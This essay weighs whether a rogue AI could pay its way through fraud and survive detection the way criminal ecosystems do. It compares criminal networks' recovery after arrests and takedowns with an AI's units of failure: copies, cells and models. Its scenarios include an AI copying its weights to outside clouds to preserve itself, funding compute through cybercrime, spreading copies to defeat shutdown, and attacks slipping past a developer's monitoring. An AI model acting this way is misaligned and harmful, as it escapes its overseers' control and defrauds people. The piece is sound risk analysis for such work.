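# Can a rogue AI afford to be caught? Criminal ecosystems and single-system detection compared

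## The argument from ordinary crime and the objection about being caught

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and outside their control. It would have to pay for computers to run on, so researchers who study the risk have asked where the money would come from. In July 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, proposed watching for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which is an AI's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and adjust to obstacles without human help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts METR's steps for ARA, which include making money "through freelance work or cybercrime" and spending it on more computing power. Cryptocurrency makes the spending easy, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts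 Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats an AI that can acquire it as able to acquire resources in general.

The argument from ordinary crime is meant to show that earning money would also be easy. People of ordinary ability make large sums from fraud, so an AI of ordinary ability could fund itself the same way.

Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that, in 452,868 complaints, or about $39,000 a complaint. The true figure is probably far higher, because most victims are too embarrassed to come forward. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, estimates that Americans actually lost close to $200 billion in 2024, according to *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press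 and FRONTLINE investigation carried by Fortune.

An AI's running costs look tiny beside these sums. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* supposes that a GPU (the kind of processor on which AI models run) rents for $1 an hour. If an AI can earn $1 an hour continuously and without help, it can rent a second machine, then a third, and its numbers grow exponentially until something stops them. At that price, a GPU costs $8,760 a year. The average loss in a fraud complaint would pay for four GPUs for a year, and a thousandth of the FBI's fraud total would pay for about 2,000. A large model needs several GPUs at once, but even at ten per instance, that thousandth would run about 200 instances all year.

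The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, its costliest category in 2025 at $7.2 billion, to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour. Nobody chose those workers for their skill at fraud, which suggests that talking a victim out of his savings takes no rare talent. But other people run the compounds, build the fake trading sites and move the money, and an AI on its own would have to do all of that or pay someone to do it.

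A rogue AI may also be weak at the skills fraudsters use to stay out of jail. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents did significantly worse on challenges that call for strategic judgment, stealth and a grasp of what an adversary will do. An AI could write better messages to victims than most criminals do and still be worse at hiding.

In the comments on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a critic argued that rogue AIs would be constantly fighting off people's attempts to detect them and shut them down. The essay's author agreed that defences would slow such AIs a lot, but still worried about an AI whose only goal is to clone itself, which might need to do little more than earn enough to cover its costs. The objection begins here, because an AI that covers its costs could still be detected and shut down.

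### What the objection claims

In numbered form, the objection is this:

1. A population of offenders earned the total. No single offender did.
2. That population outlives the arrest of its members, because others take their places.
3. A single AI is one actor.
4. The discovery of that actor could stop all of it.
5. So the criminals' record does not show that the AI would last.

The conclusion is only that fraud statistics are not evidence that a rogue AI would last for years, though one still might.

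The premises about crime are the easier ones to defend. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, arrested six people in Noida whose network had, by the FBI's count, taken more than $48.7 million from over 600 Americans. A month earlier, officers in San Diego had acted against an alleged network of nineteen people who the FBI says took over $40 million from some 500 older victims. Both cases involve what the FBI calls call centre fraud, which cost victims more than $2.9 billion in 2025, even though the FBI helped bring about roughly 175 arrests in India that year. Even if the two networks took all their money in 2025, they would account for about 3% of that total.

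This points to a fault in the original argument that is easy to miss. A market's total earnings don't show how long offenders last before they are caught. Imagine two fraud markets, each worth $10 million a year. In one, a hundred offenders work all year and make $100,000 each. In the other, the police catch every offender after a month, and a newcomer steps in the next day. A hundred people are still at work at any moment, earning at the same rate, so the market still takes in $10 million. But 1,200 people have passed through it, and each made about $8,300 before being arrested. The yearly total depends only on how many offenders are active at any moment and how fast they earn.

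These two markets have the same total, but they are very different for a newcomer who wants to stay in business. Getting caught is also a greater setback for an AI that is deleted than for a human, who can eventually leave prison and start again.

(A victim's loss is not an offender's income, either. The FBI's recovery team, working with banks, froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in the thefts it took up in 2025. This matters less, given how little money the AI would need.)

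A similar argument uses a government as its example instead of a fraudster. North Korea has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI released without safeguards could use the same methods. An AI could try them, but no police force can arrest North Korea, which also has many people to do the work. According to the FBI, it reportedly sent thousands of them around the world to get remote IT jobs by deception and earn money for its weapons programme. If an employer discovers one, the others keep earning. So this comparison also depends on a large organisation, which a lone AI might not have.

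The two remaining premises are about the AI. The first, that discovery could stop all of it, fits today's systems reasonably well. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* argues that individual AI agents are already going rogue in a small way, but aren't capable enough to prevent anyone from unplugging the computer. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that if even one stronger system gets loose, people may never regain control. Both could be right, since they describe systems with different capabilities. Whether the second premise, that a single AI is one actor, is true depends on how one counts actors.

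### Units that can fail

Counting AIs is harder than counting people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection and calls in agents built on other companies' models. In the process, the group gains unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether this group is one wrongdoer, eighteen or more. Arbel and colleagues are lawyers and philosophers looking for something the law can punish, so they want to sort AIs by their goals. The question here is failure tolerance, the ability of a group or system to keep working after some of its parts are caught, removed or broken, so the useful unit is whatever one discovery can remove.

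People who run AI agents already work with several such units. Salesforce's MuleSoft has built an "Agent Kill Switch" with which, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes it, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A wider set is needed to compare AI with crime:

| In crime | What ends it | In AI | What ends it |
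|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | An arrest | Copy: one running instance of a model | Stopping one process |
| Crew | A raid | Cell: a group of copies with its own hardware, money and accounts, apart from other groups | Seizing those machines and accounts |
| Service that many crews buy from | A takedown: a police or company action that removes the service, its servers or its leaders | Model: one set of weights | Stopping every copy and deleting the weights everywhere |
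| Market, or criminal ecosystem: all the offenders, crews and service sellers in a line of crime | No one arrest or raid | All rogue systems, whatever models they run on | Action against every model involved |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and many copies can run from the same weights.

The rows show how easily either side can skew the comparison by choosing mismatched units. One copy of an AI looks hopelessly fragile beside the whole fraud market, but so does any one fraudster. In that form, the objection would also imply that fraud can't support a fraudster, a conclusion nobody draws. A whole model looks nearly indestructible beside one offender, since it can have thousands of copies at work while he can be jailed, but this comparison leaves out his accomplices.

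It is fairer to compare within the same row, an offender with a copy and a crew with a cell. Even these matches are imperfect, because the members of a crew are different people while the copies of a model run from identical weights. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* suggests that a widely known event, such as a news story, could turn many or most copies of an AI rogue at the same time. An operator can stop a single copy that misbehaves because of something peculiar to its task and carry on, but if all the copies turn together, the operator has to withdraw the whole model. The objection is about what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one event removes many parts at once. Fraud as a whole has few such events, but a model may be inherently exposed to one.

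The comparison also depends on whose survival is at stake. An arrested fraudster gains nothing when another man takes over his phone. An AI copy facing deletion might be in the same position, or it might count its goal as safe as long as other copies pursue it. Arbel and colleagues note that a cluster of AIs can share identical goals or have competing ones. The bottom row of the table addresses whether rogue AI would persist as a public problem, but whether the risk of discovery would deter a particular AI depends on what that AI would count as surviving.

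### Three cases and three replies

How much of a rogue AI can be removed after one discovery depends mostly on who holds its weights and whose machines its copies run on. There are three main cases.

In case A, a model runs only on its developer's servers. The developer holds the only weights and can stop every copy. This case also includes some agents that seem to run elsewhere. METR's original ARA framework did not require an AI to take its weights with it, so the agent could be a program on a rented machine that sends each request to the developer's model. Such an agent can have its own bank balance, but it stops working when the developer closes the account. Money matters least in this case because the developer is already paying for the hardware. Discovery is still far from certain. Axios reports that when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran 40 simulated attacks past its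 own monitoring ten times each, half of them escaped detection every time.

In case B, copies of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) run on machines the developer does not control. The AI may have copied itself out, or someone may have stolen it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI inside a major laboratory that begins acting to preserve itself, copies its weights to outside cloud computers over several weeks, and pays for more computing with money it has earned. This AI moves from case A to case B. The argument from ordinary crime matters most in case B, because the AI now has expenses to cover. The developer can no longer shut it down alone. Others have to find the copies, stop them from acting (containment), and then remove them all (eradication).

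In case C, many unrelated parties run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, and some of them might deliberately set it to commit crimes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release self-copying AI from an AI that copies itself on its own initiative, and notes that an AI acting alone faces additional barriers. An open-weight model may not have to overcome those barriers, since willing humans can launch it. Case C most resembles a criminal ecosystem because the operators don't know each other and, if one is arrested, the rest still have everything they need. The claim that a single AI is one actor is also hardest to defend in this case.

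Defenders of the argument from ordinary crime have three replies to the objection.

One reply is that the AI would be many copies rather than a single actor. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes AIs with human-like skills that are as numerous as humans or more so. A group that large could survive losing members every day, just as fraud continues even though fraudsters are caught every day, provided that no single event removes all the copies at once.

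One reply is distributed replication, in which copies of the AI can spread beyond the developer's reach. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once an AI replicates reliably, shutting down servers no longer works.

One reply is that nobody would organise a coordinated shutdown in time, if at all. Such a shutdown would require developers, hosting companies or governments to act together to stop every copy of a system. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* expresses great uncertainty, in light of the response to Covid, about how strongly or competently society would react.

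## How criminal networks replace the people they lose

Fraud totals are consistent with the objection's second premise, that a population of offenders outlives the arrest of its members, but they don't show how those members are replaced. Researchers have studied replacement by treating a criminal group as a network, with people as points and working relationships as ties between them. They have mostly studied drug traffickers and the Sicilian Mafia rather than fraudsters, and they usually simulate the arrests.

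### What happens after an arrest

When police arrest a man who drives drugs from a port to a warehouse, the person who hands him the goods, the person who receives them and the person who pays him all lose a contact, at least in part. According to *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, a paper on dark web crime, a prisoner keeps some of his ties. But an offender known to others only as an online account disappears from the network altogether.

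The driver's contacts have to wonder how the police found him. According to Ficara, Curreri and colleagues (2022), in *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption*, they will probably suspect that someone close to him is an informant, that he has confessed and exposed the others, or that the police are watching them too. Agreste, Catanese and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Resilience of Mafia Syndicates*, report from judicial documents that Mafia members may react by suspending their illegal business for a while.

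A group's ability to keep moving drugs while it replaces a lost member depends on its redundancy, meaning its spare people and ties. If three other men drive the same route, the loss of one driver hardly matters. Cavallaro, Ficara and colleagues (2020), in *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, link redundancy to the number and strength of the relationships among members. A group with many strong ties still works when one of them breaks, and it has more candidates for a vacant job. Some jobs have few candidates, though. Making synthetic drugs takes someone who knows chemistry, and losing him can seriously damage a group even if he had few contacts in it.

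Next, someone new takes over the vacant job. The driver's contacts often find a replacement among people they already know, because criminal partnerships tend to grow out of kinship, friendship and other existing ties. They need someone they can trust at a time when they trust each other less than usual. When police arrested the Mafia boss Salvatore Lo Piccolo, they found a code of conduct that required a third person to introduce members to each other.

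A go-between who connects two groups is harder to replace than a driver, because his successor needs the trust of both groups. *Network disruption via continuous batch removal* (Jia, De Meo and colleagues, 2024) argues that gangs struggle to fill such a position quickly. They can reorganise fast in other ways, by choosing new leaders and changing how they communicate and recruit.

### Security against efficiency

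Each tie between members of a criminal network makes crimes easier to organise but gives the police another way to trace the network. Researchers call this the trade-off between security and efficiency. *Sociometric network analysis in illicit drugs research*, a review of work on drug networks, contrasts dense networks, which are efficient but have easily spotted central players, with safer networks made up of small subgroups of trusted contacts. Mafia bosses strongly favour security. In the syndicate that Agreste and colleagues studied, they dealt with only a handful of associates. Bosses also often send orders as handwritten notes, which phone taps can't intercept but which someone must deliver by hand.

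Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, built a simulation around this trade-off. They wanted to explain cases like Operation Venetic, which led to more than 800 arrests in 2020, yet the Dutch and British drug markets were thriving within months. The Dutch National Police gave them intelligence on criminal organisations for 2006 to 2023 (elsewhere the paper gives 2009 as the first year). Removing everyone whose role was unknown left a network of 295 people and 603 ties. Most were traders, and some roles, such as electrician, were rare. People mainly had ties to others with different roles, so someone who lost his transporter would probably have to ask around for another.

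In the model, each person has a role, and a crew needs someone in every role. A person who commits crimes receives

payoff = b × (possible crews in which everyone is an active criminal) − c × (all his possible crews)

where b is the reward from a working crew and c is the cost of the visibility that comes with each possible one. Crime therefore pays when the share of his possible crews that actually work is greater than c/b. The researchers chose the value of c/b that best reproduced the Dutch network, which was 0.11. At that value, a man with 100 possible crews comes out ahead if 12 of them work and behind if only ten do.

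The formula also shows why ties become sparser under pressure. If one of his contacts gives up crime, every crew that needed that contact stops paying him but still adds to his exposure, so he does better by dropping the contact.

However, people in the model don't always choose the higher payoff. They accept a change with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/ε)), where Δ is the gain in payoff and ε is the "decision error". At the fitted ε of 11, a person accepts a gain of 11 units 73% of the time and a gain of one unit only 52% of the time.

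The researchers then simulated three interventions by the authorities. An arrest cut a person off from everyone else. Reintegration, which represented social programmes, gave him new contacts at random. Recruiting him as an informant made him a non-criminal, while his contacts carried on as before. The simulated authorities intervened between one and 20 times, and afterwards people could form new ties only with contacts of their existing contacts.

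Many of the networks went back to their earlier level of crime, especially after random arrests. The best arrests were those of people with high betweenness, which measures how often someone sits on the shortest chain of contacts between two others. Even these reduced crime only for a time. (The results for informants are muddled: the paper recommends well-connected targets in one passage and random ones in another.)

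Some interventions increased crime while leaving fewer ties within the criminal network, an effect that van Elteren and colleagues call "criminal opacity amplification". The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) attributes this to the network regrouping into smaller, more specialised groups that police find harder to monitor.

This second result needs some caution because the researchers judged each intervention by the largest departure from the earlier level of crime, up or down, at any time afterwards. That measure picks up brief spikes, and they report that failed interventions often caused a temporary surge before crime returned to its old level. The simulation is therefore better evidence that networks recover than that arrests make crime permanently worse. It may even understate recovery, because its population was fixed, while real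 offenders can also recruit outsiders.

### When customers do the replacing

When a market loses a vendor, customers can buy from another. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, studied this on Silk Road 3.1, a darknet market where people buy drugs anonymously and receive them by post. Their data cover 16,847 exchanges between 7,126 buyers and 169 vendors during the site's first 14 months, from January 2017 to February 2018.

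They first tested the market as a fixed network, in which nobody reacts to an attack, and it looked fragile. A tenth of the vendors took part in 56% of the transactions. Removing ten vendors left a fifth of the buyers with no supplier, and removing 35% of the vendors destroyed the network.

Then they let buyers react. They estimated from the data how buyers choose vendors, gave simulated buyers the same habits, and attacked the market in three ways:

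- A targeted attack deleted the best-connected vendors.
- A weak link attack deleted the buyers with the fewest connections, much as police might round up minor customers.
- A signal attack lowered the vendors' sales ratings.

The researchers ran each attack 100 times at each of four strengths, from 20% to 80%, and did another 100 runs without an attack.

At the lowest strength, the targeted attack removed the top fifth of vendors but had no statistically significant effect on the number of transactions, even though just a tenth of vendors had taken part in most of the trade. Presumably the buyers went to the vendors who remained. But this replacement had a limit, and transactions dropped steeply when the attack removed the top 40%. The other two attacks each cut transactions by about 13%, or roughly 750 purchases, at the lowest strength, but at high strengths the targeted attack did more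 damage than either.

The buyers who stayed also became more careful. They bought less often and only from vendors with good reputations, which concentrated trade on a few prominent sellers and made the market more vulnerable to the next attack. In the simulation by van Elteren and colleagues, pressure could instead thin out the network's ties and make the network harder for police to track, although they add that sparser ties may also leave it open to future attacks. The difference may lie in how people decide whom to trust. On Silk Road 3.1 everyone saw the same public ratings, so cautious buyers converged on the same vendors. Each smuggler relies on a different set of personal contacts, so caution scatters a smuggling network into small groups.

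### Random arrests and well-chosen ones

In a hypothetical crew of 21 people, one broker knows the other 20, who don't know each other. If police arrest members at random, they will reach the broker on the eleventh arrest on average, and until then the remaining members can still contact each other through him. If police arrest the broker first, the other 20 have no way to reach each other. If all 21 knew each other, it wouldn't matter whom police arrested first, because the remaining 20 could still contact each other directly.

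Agreste and colleagues summarise research on computer networks and the web, which found that random losses barely affect a network in which a few points hold most of the ties, but losing those few points quickly breaks it up. When ties are spread evenly, the choice of target matters much less. Most real networks fall between these extremes.

Agreste and colleagues used ten years of judicial documents on a Mafia syndicate in northern Sicily to map two networks, one of phone calls among suspects and one of joint involvement in crimes. Cavallaro and colleagues used records of meetings and phone calls from Operation Montagna, which investigated two Sicilian Mafia clans until 2007. Both teams measured the largest connected group, meaning the largest set of people who can all reach each other through a chain of contacts.

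| Network | People | Ties | Simulated arrests | Largest connected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls, Agreste and colleagues | 1,716 | 8,481 | Under 5%, best-connected, all at once | Breaks up completely |
| The same | 1,716 | 8,481 | Random, rising from 5% to 25% | Shrinks steadily, by about 24% |
| Shared crimes, Agreste and colleagues | 104 | 2,596 | Top 5%, all at once | Shrinks by about 5% |
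| Meetings and calls, Cavallaro and colleagues | 101 and 100 | 256 and 124 | Under 5%, highest betweenness | Shrinks by up to 70% |

The shared-crimes network held together because each of its 104 members had ties to about 50 others. In the simulation, arresting five members at once removed no one else from the connected group. Arresting the same share one at a time shrank the group by up to 65%, presumably because the simulated police could choose each new target from the network left after the last arrest. But the simulated members did not reorganise between arrests, and Agreste and colleagues note that real Mafia syndicates adapt almost instantly.

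Other work on Operation Montagna supports this. Ficara and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing whom to arrest and found random choice the least effective. Removing the most central people broke up both networks after about 20 arrests. Choosing people by their job worked as badly as choosing at random, except when the targets were *caporegimes*, captains who each run a crew of soldiers. Jia and colleagues report that removing 20% of a Mafia network cut its largest connected group to seven people, about 5% of its original size. These findings support each other less than they seem to, because all three teams used the same court order about the same two clans.

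Police would also have to know whom to target. Degree, the number of a person's ties, was the best guide in the phone network of Agreste and colleagues, while betweenness, how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others, was best in the networks of Cavallaro and colleagues. Neither measure reliably identifies the bosses. In the shared-crimes network, the leaders were among the people with the fewest ties, and six of the syndicate's members never appeared in the phone records.

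A more basic problem is that the size of the largest connected group doesn't measure how much crime a network commits. Jia and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal because people who can't reach each other can't coordinate. That is true of a job that needs the whole clan, but if a network splits into four fragments and each has a supplier, a driver and a seller, all four can stay in business. In terms of the first section's table, the Mafia simulations show how to break up a crew, and a criminal ecosystem can survive the loss of many crews.

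The Mafia simulations also did not let the survivors rebuild. According to *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police*, a network takes a characteristic time to settle after an attack, and police who strike again before then can treat it as if it were not changing. The Mafia results therefore apply best to police who can make arrests in quick succession, but Mafia investigations take years. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparisons in which Mafia-type networks broke up more easily than decentralised terrorist ones but often recovered faster.

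Targeted arrests still seem to have some advantage over random ones when a network can adapt. In *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations*, Bright, Greenhill and colleagues (2017) compared five ways of choosing targets with random removal, both with and without adaptation, and found that arresting people with high betweenness disrupted the network in the fewest steps. In *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, Diviák (2024) simulated attacks on a real street gang and warned that a network may become more cohesive as it recovers.

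In all these simulations, police have to find people and remove them. Arresting one trader doesn't make the others stop work. Removing the right 5% can cut the rest off from each other, but it leaves the other 95% at large, with their skills and some of their contacts. By contrast, if a developer withdraws an AI model that runs only on its own servers, no copies remain to regroup.

### What the data and the simulations miss

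Police can only record the people they notice. Surveillance of large organisations often misses critical communications, as Lambiotte (2025) points out, and in smaller ones intelligence can go missing through corruption or poor judgment. The law also limits how long police can listen. In Italy, they may tap a suspect's phone for up to 40 days, plus an extension of up to 20.

Operation Montagna gives a rough idea of how many people this leaves out. Police identified 101 people by watching meetings and 100 by tapping phones. Only 47 were in both groups, so police identified 154 people in total. If the two methods had found people independently, the overlap would imply a network of about 215 (101 × 100 ÷ 47), of whom police missed around 60. The true number could be quite different. For instance, bosses avoid phones, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high.

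Criminal networks probably look more fragile than they are because the data leave out some people and ties. Two halves of a network that seem to separate after an arrest may still be connected through a cousin the police never noticed. The sample of networks that researchers can study is also biased. Duxbury and Haynie observe that court and police records mostly describe groups that police have already caught, and the groups best at replacing people may not be among them. Their own data, recorded while a market was still running, avoid this problem.

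Researchers also have to make assumptions about how a network recovers. Van Elteren and colleagues fitted their model to the ties in the police data, which is a weaker test than comparing its predictions with what happened after real arrests. They assumed that everyone in the data was an active criminal, and that people reconsider their contacts about as often as they reconsider crime. Steps in the model don't correspond to days or months, so it can't be used to estimate how long a real network would take to recover. Duxbury and Haynie based their simulated buyers' habits on real purchases, but they had to assume that buyers would judge vendors by the same criteria after an attack as before it.

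None of these networks is a fraud crew. Drug traffickers have to move goods through ports and warehouses, and some need a chemist. The two Mafia clans in Operation Montagna made their money from public contracts, which takes local influence that a newcomer can't gain in a week. A fraud crew needs callers, and the scam compounds that the FBI describes fill those jobs with forced labour. A fraud crew also has no regular customers to win back after a raid, because it can call new strangers. This suggests that fraud crews replace callers more easily than drug networks replace specialists. The people who launder the money may be much harder to replace, and only the aftermath of real takedowns can show how much losing them slows a fraud business.

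## What happened to fraud and cybercrime after major takedowns

If launderers are harder to replace than callers, closing a marketplace where scammers hire launderers should hurt the whole scam business. One such marketplace, Huione Guarantee, closed in May 2025. It was by far the largest online criminal marketplace on record.

Huione was a guarantee marketplace, a network of Chinese-language chat groups on the messaging app Telegram. *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson for the British defence think tank RUSI, explains how such marketplaces work. A scam operator needs people to target, a way to reach and deceive them, and a way to launder the money they pay. Merchants on the marketplace sell all three. Each merchant leaves a deposit, which the marketplace can use to compensate a customer whose order never arrives. Customers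 pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency that the company Tether issues and aims to keep at one dollar.

### The largest marketplace closes and its merchants move

The marketplace Huione Guarantee opened in 2021 and handled at least $31 billion in payments, about thirty times as much as AlphaBay, once a leading darknet market. It belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to designate the group a "primary money laundering concern". Telegram then banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, and the marketplace announced that it was closing.

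After the closure, much of Huione's business continued under another name. Huione encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, a marketplace in which it owned a large stake. RUSI's commentary puts Tudou's trade at a further $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) gives a lower figure of just over $12 billion. Even that is more than a third of what Huione handled in about four years.

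*The Tudou Succession*, by the security company Flare, describes how three rivals each announced after Tudou's closure that they had acquired it, although they have different staff and no money moves between them. Much of the trade went to a fourth marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee. Telegram had banned Xinbi's channels in the same month as Huione's, but Xinbi opened new ones. It now has more than half a million users and handles $35 million a day.

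So the merchants moved first to Tudou, which Huione partly owned, and then largely to Xinbi, a competitor. It is less clear whether the trade shrank. If all of Tudou's $14.6 billion came in the roughly eight months after Huione closed, it averaged about $60 million a day, well above Xinbi's current rate. But Tudou was already trading before Huione closed, so its true average for those months was lower. Some trade may have disappeared, or it may have scattered among the dozens of smaller guarantee marketplaces.

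These figures also measure payments between criminals rather than victims' losses, and the same stolen dollar can pass through a marketplace more than once. The rise in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 makes a collapse in fraud after May unlikely, but a yearly total can't show a smaller or shorter dip.

### The Prince Group and the scam compounds

In October 2025 the US and British governments sanctioned the Prince Group, another Cambodian conglomerate, which investigators allege was a front for a multibillion-dollar business in scam centres, human trafficking and money laundering. Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds* reports that the US Justice Department also announced it had seized $15 billion in bitcoin linked to scams that the group and its head, Chen Zhi, allegedly ran. Cambodia deported Chen to China on 6 January 2026, according to NYSEAN's *Raids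 across Phnom Penh and Surrounding Areas Disperse Scam Workers*.

The lost bitcoin alone was worth roughly what the whole Cambodian scam industry earns in a year. Researchers estimate those earnings at $12.5 billion to $19 billion, though CNA's *'Insane scale'* cautions that the figures are difficult to verify.

The investigation then spread to Huione. In April 2026 China had Huione Group's chairman, Li Xiong, extradited. The Chinese authorities describe Huione as a subsidiary of the Prince Group. If they are right, two of the most important organizations in the fraud business were part of the same enterprise, and the Prince Group's fall helped bring down Huione.

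The effects on the ground were visible. Mahtani (2026), in *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions*, describes luxury towers in Phnom Penh where entire floors stood deserted after police raids. At My Casino, a complex in Kampot province, workers reportedly fled after the authorities detained its alleged boss, the tycoon Ly Kuong. The provincial police chief told reporters that he had about 1,300 police and military police and couldn't stop the 6,000 to 7,000 people who left, as Business Today's *Cambodia seals 190 alleged scam centres in sweeping crackdown on fraud networks* (2026) recounts. Police made no arrests inside. One detention had emptied a compound the size of a small town, but anyone there who wanted to go on scamming was free to do it elsewhere. (Many others were captives who wanted to go home.)

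Cambodia had begun a national crackdown in July 2025, before the sanctions. By the end of October 2026, the authorities had acted against 972 scam locations, deported 23,760 foreigners and jailed 5,032 suspects to await trial, according to official totals reported by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). The government had already claimed in August that the country no longer hosted any scam compounds, as the Associated Press reported in *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026).

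The official figures are hard to reconcile. Báo Gia Lai's *Campuchia triệt phá 86 ổ lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026), from a Vietnamese newspaper, reports that 5,778 suspects had been charged and detained by the end of September, more than the total a month later. Officials also claimed in March to have arrested and deported 30,000 foreigners, which is again more than the later total. The agencies may be counting different things, but CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) notes that the government has not provided a full list of the sites it raided, so outsiders can't check.

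For *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), Amnesty International researchers identified 86 scam compounds, visited 75 of them and interviewed 73 people who had been held in compounds. They found credible evidence that police or other officials had entered 24 of the compounds between July 2025 and April 2026 to rescue people, arrest someone or investigate. Seven others had mass escapes or releases with no reports of police present.

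Amnesty acknowledges that it probably missed some raids. The government has rejected its findings, according to Interaksyon's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centers still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). Officials also give a figure of 86, for the large centres they say they closed. This may be a coincidence, since nobody can tell without their list whether these are the same centres.

Survivors' accounts show how a crew can keep operating after police raid its building. In early 2026, managers at a compound in Chrey Thum ordered their captives into a car because police were coming, then had them driven across the country to another site near Poipet. Amnesty found at least four cases in which managers moved people to evade the police. Officials entered 24 compounds, and people reported abuses at three of them afterwards.

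By late 2026 the scam business seemed smaller in Cambodia, or at least harder to see. The head of the government's anti-scam secretariat said in November that it had shut 86 large centres, the same number as at the end of August. Over roughly the same period, the count of raided locations rose from 663 to 972. If both counts cover the same kind of raid, police found about 300 more sites in two months without closing another large one. That fits officials' warning that scammers are moving into rented houses, flats, guesthouses, vehicles and cafés. In June, Interpol analyst Stephanie Baroud had told the Miami Herald (2026) that scam centres were splitting up in this way and "popping up in other places".

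Some operators try to set up in other countries. Toh's *US Cyberscam Crackdown May End Cambodian Honeymoon* reports that in April 2026 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who, they said, had managed a scam compound in Myanmar and tried to open another in Cambodia. In the same article, Mark Farmaner, director of Burma Campaign UK, says that when police remove the leaders of a scam centre, more junior members take their place.

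No one has published a reliable measure of how much fraud the crackdown prevented. The authorities said in March that activity in the compounds had halved since January, but Amnesty's Montse Ferrer complained in DW's *Has Cambodia really cut cybercrime by half?* (2026) that they don't disclose which locations they have investigated. Counts of raids and arrests only measure police activity. Measuring the drop in fraud would require data on how much victims' losses fell, and full-year loss figures for 2026 don't exist yet.

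### A takedown that researchers could measure

The best evidence comes from a much smaller business, the sale of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell them for as little as a few dollars a month to people with little technical skill, including teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game.

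In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied two waves of booter seizures by American, British and Dutch police. They had unusually good data because they helped with the operation. Before it began, they tested and ranked the booters every week. Afterwards, they hosted the page that people saw when they tried to visit a seized site, so they could count the visitors.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
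|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, of which nine had also lost sites in December |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to come back | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Seized domains registered in the US | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear effect |

The first wave of police takedowns put about half of all working booters offline. Vu and colleagues measured attacks using four sources: two networks of decoy machines that attackers try to misuse, alerts from a security company's customers, and the attack counts that booters publish to attract business. Attacks fell in all four. One decoy network recorded a drop from about 80,000 attacks a week to 40,000, while the booters' own total fell from about 55 million to 45 million. The takedowns may not explain the whole drop, because attacks also tend to decline around Christmas.

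Of the 48 seized booters, 25 reopened, usually under almost the same name, but their new sites together attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones had. The other 23 never reopened. One operator advertised his source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work.

Yet the number of attacks recovered within weeks. The two biggest surviving booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, stayed about the same size. Most of the recovery came from small new booters, none of which captured much of the market. After a similar operation in 2018, by contrast, a big booter absorbed its rivals' customers.

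By February 2023, customers who wanted to attack a website therefore had little trouble doing so, but the owner of a seized booter had roughly an even chance of reopening, and the sites that reopened had far fewer visitors. A rogue AI that ran a criminal business would be in the owner's position.

Booter operators who survive a takedown do learn from it, though. For the nine booters that police seized twice, the median time between registering a new domain and reopening on it was only one hour the second time. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed sellers, which would explain why all 11 booters returned after the second wave. Booters were still operating in April 2026, when police seized another 53 domains, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers' post on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, argues that it would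 be a success if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals.

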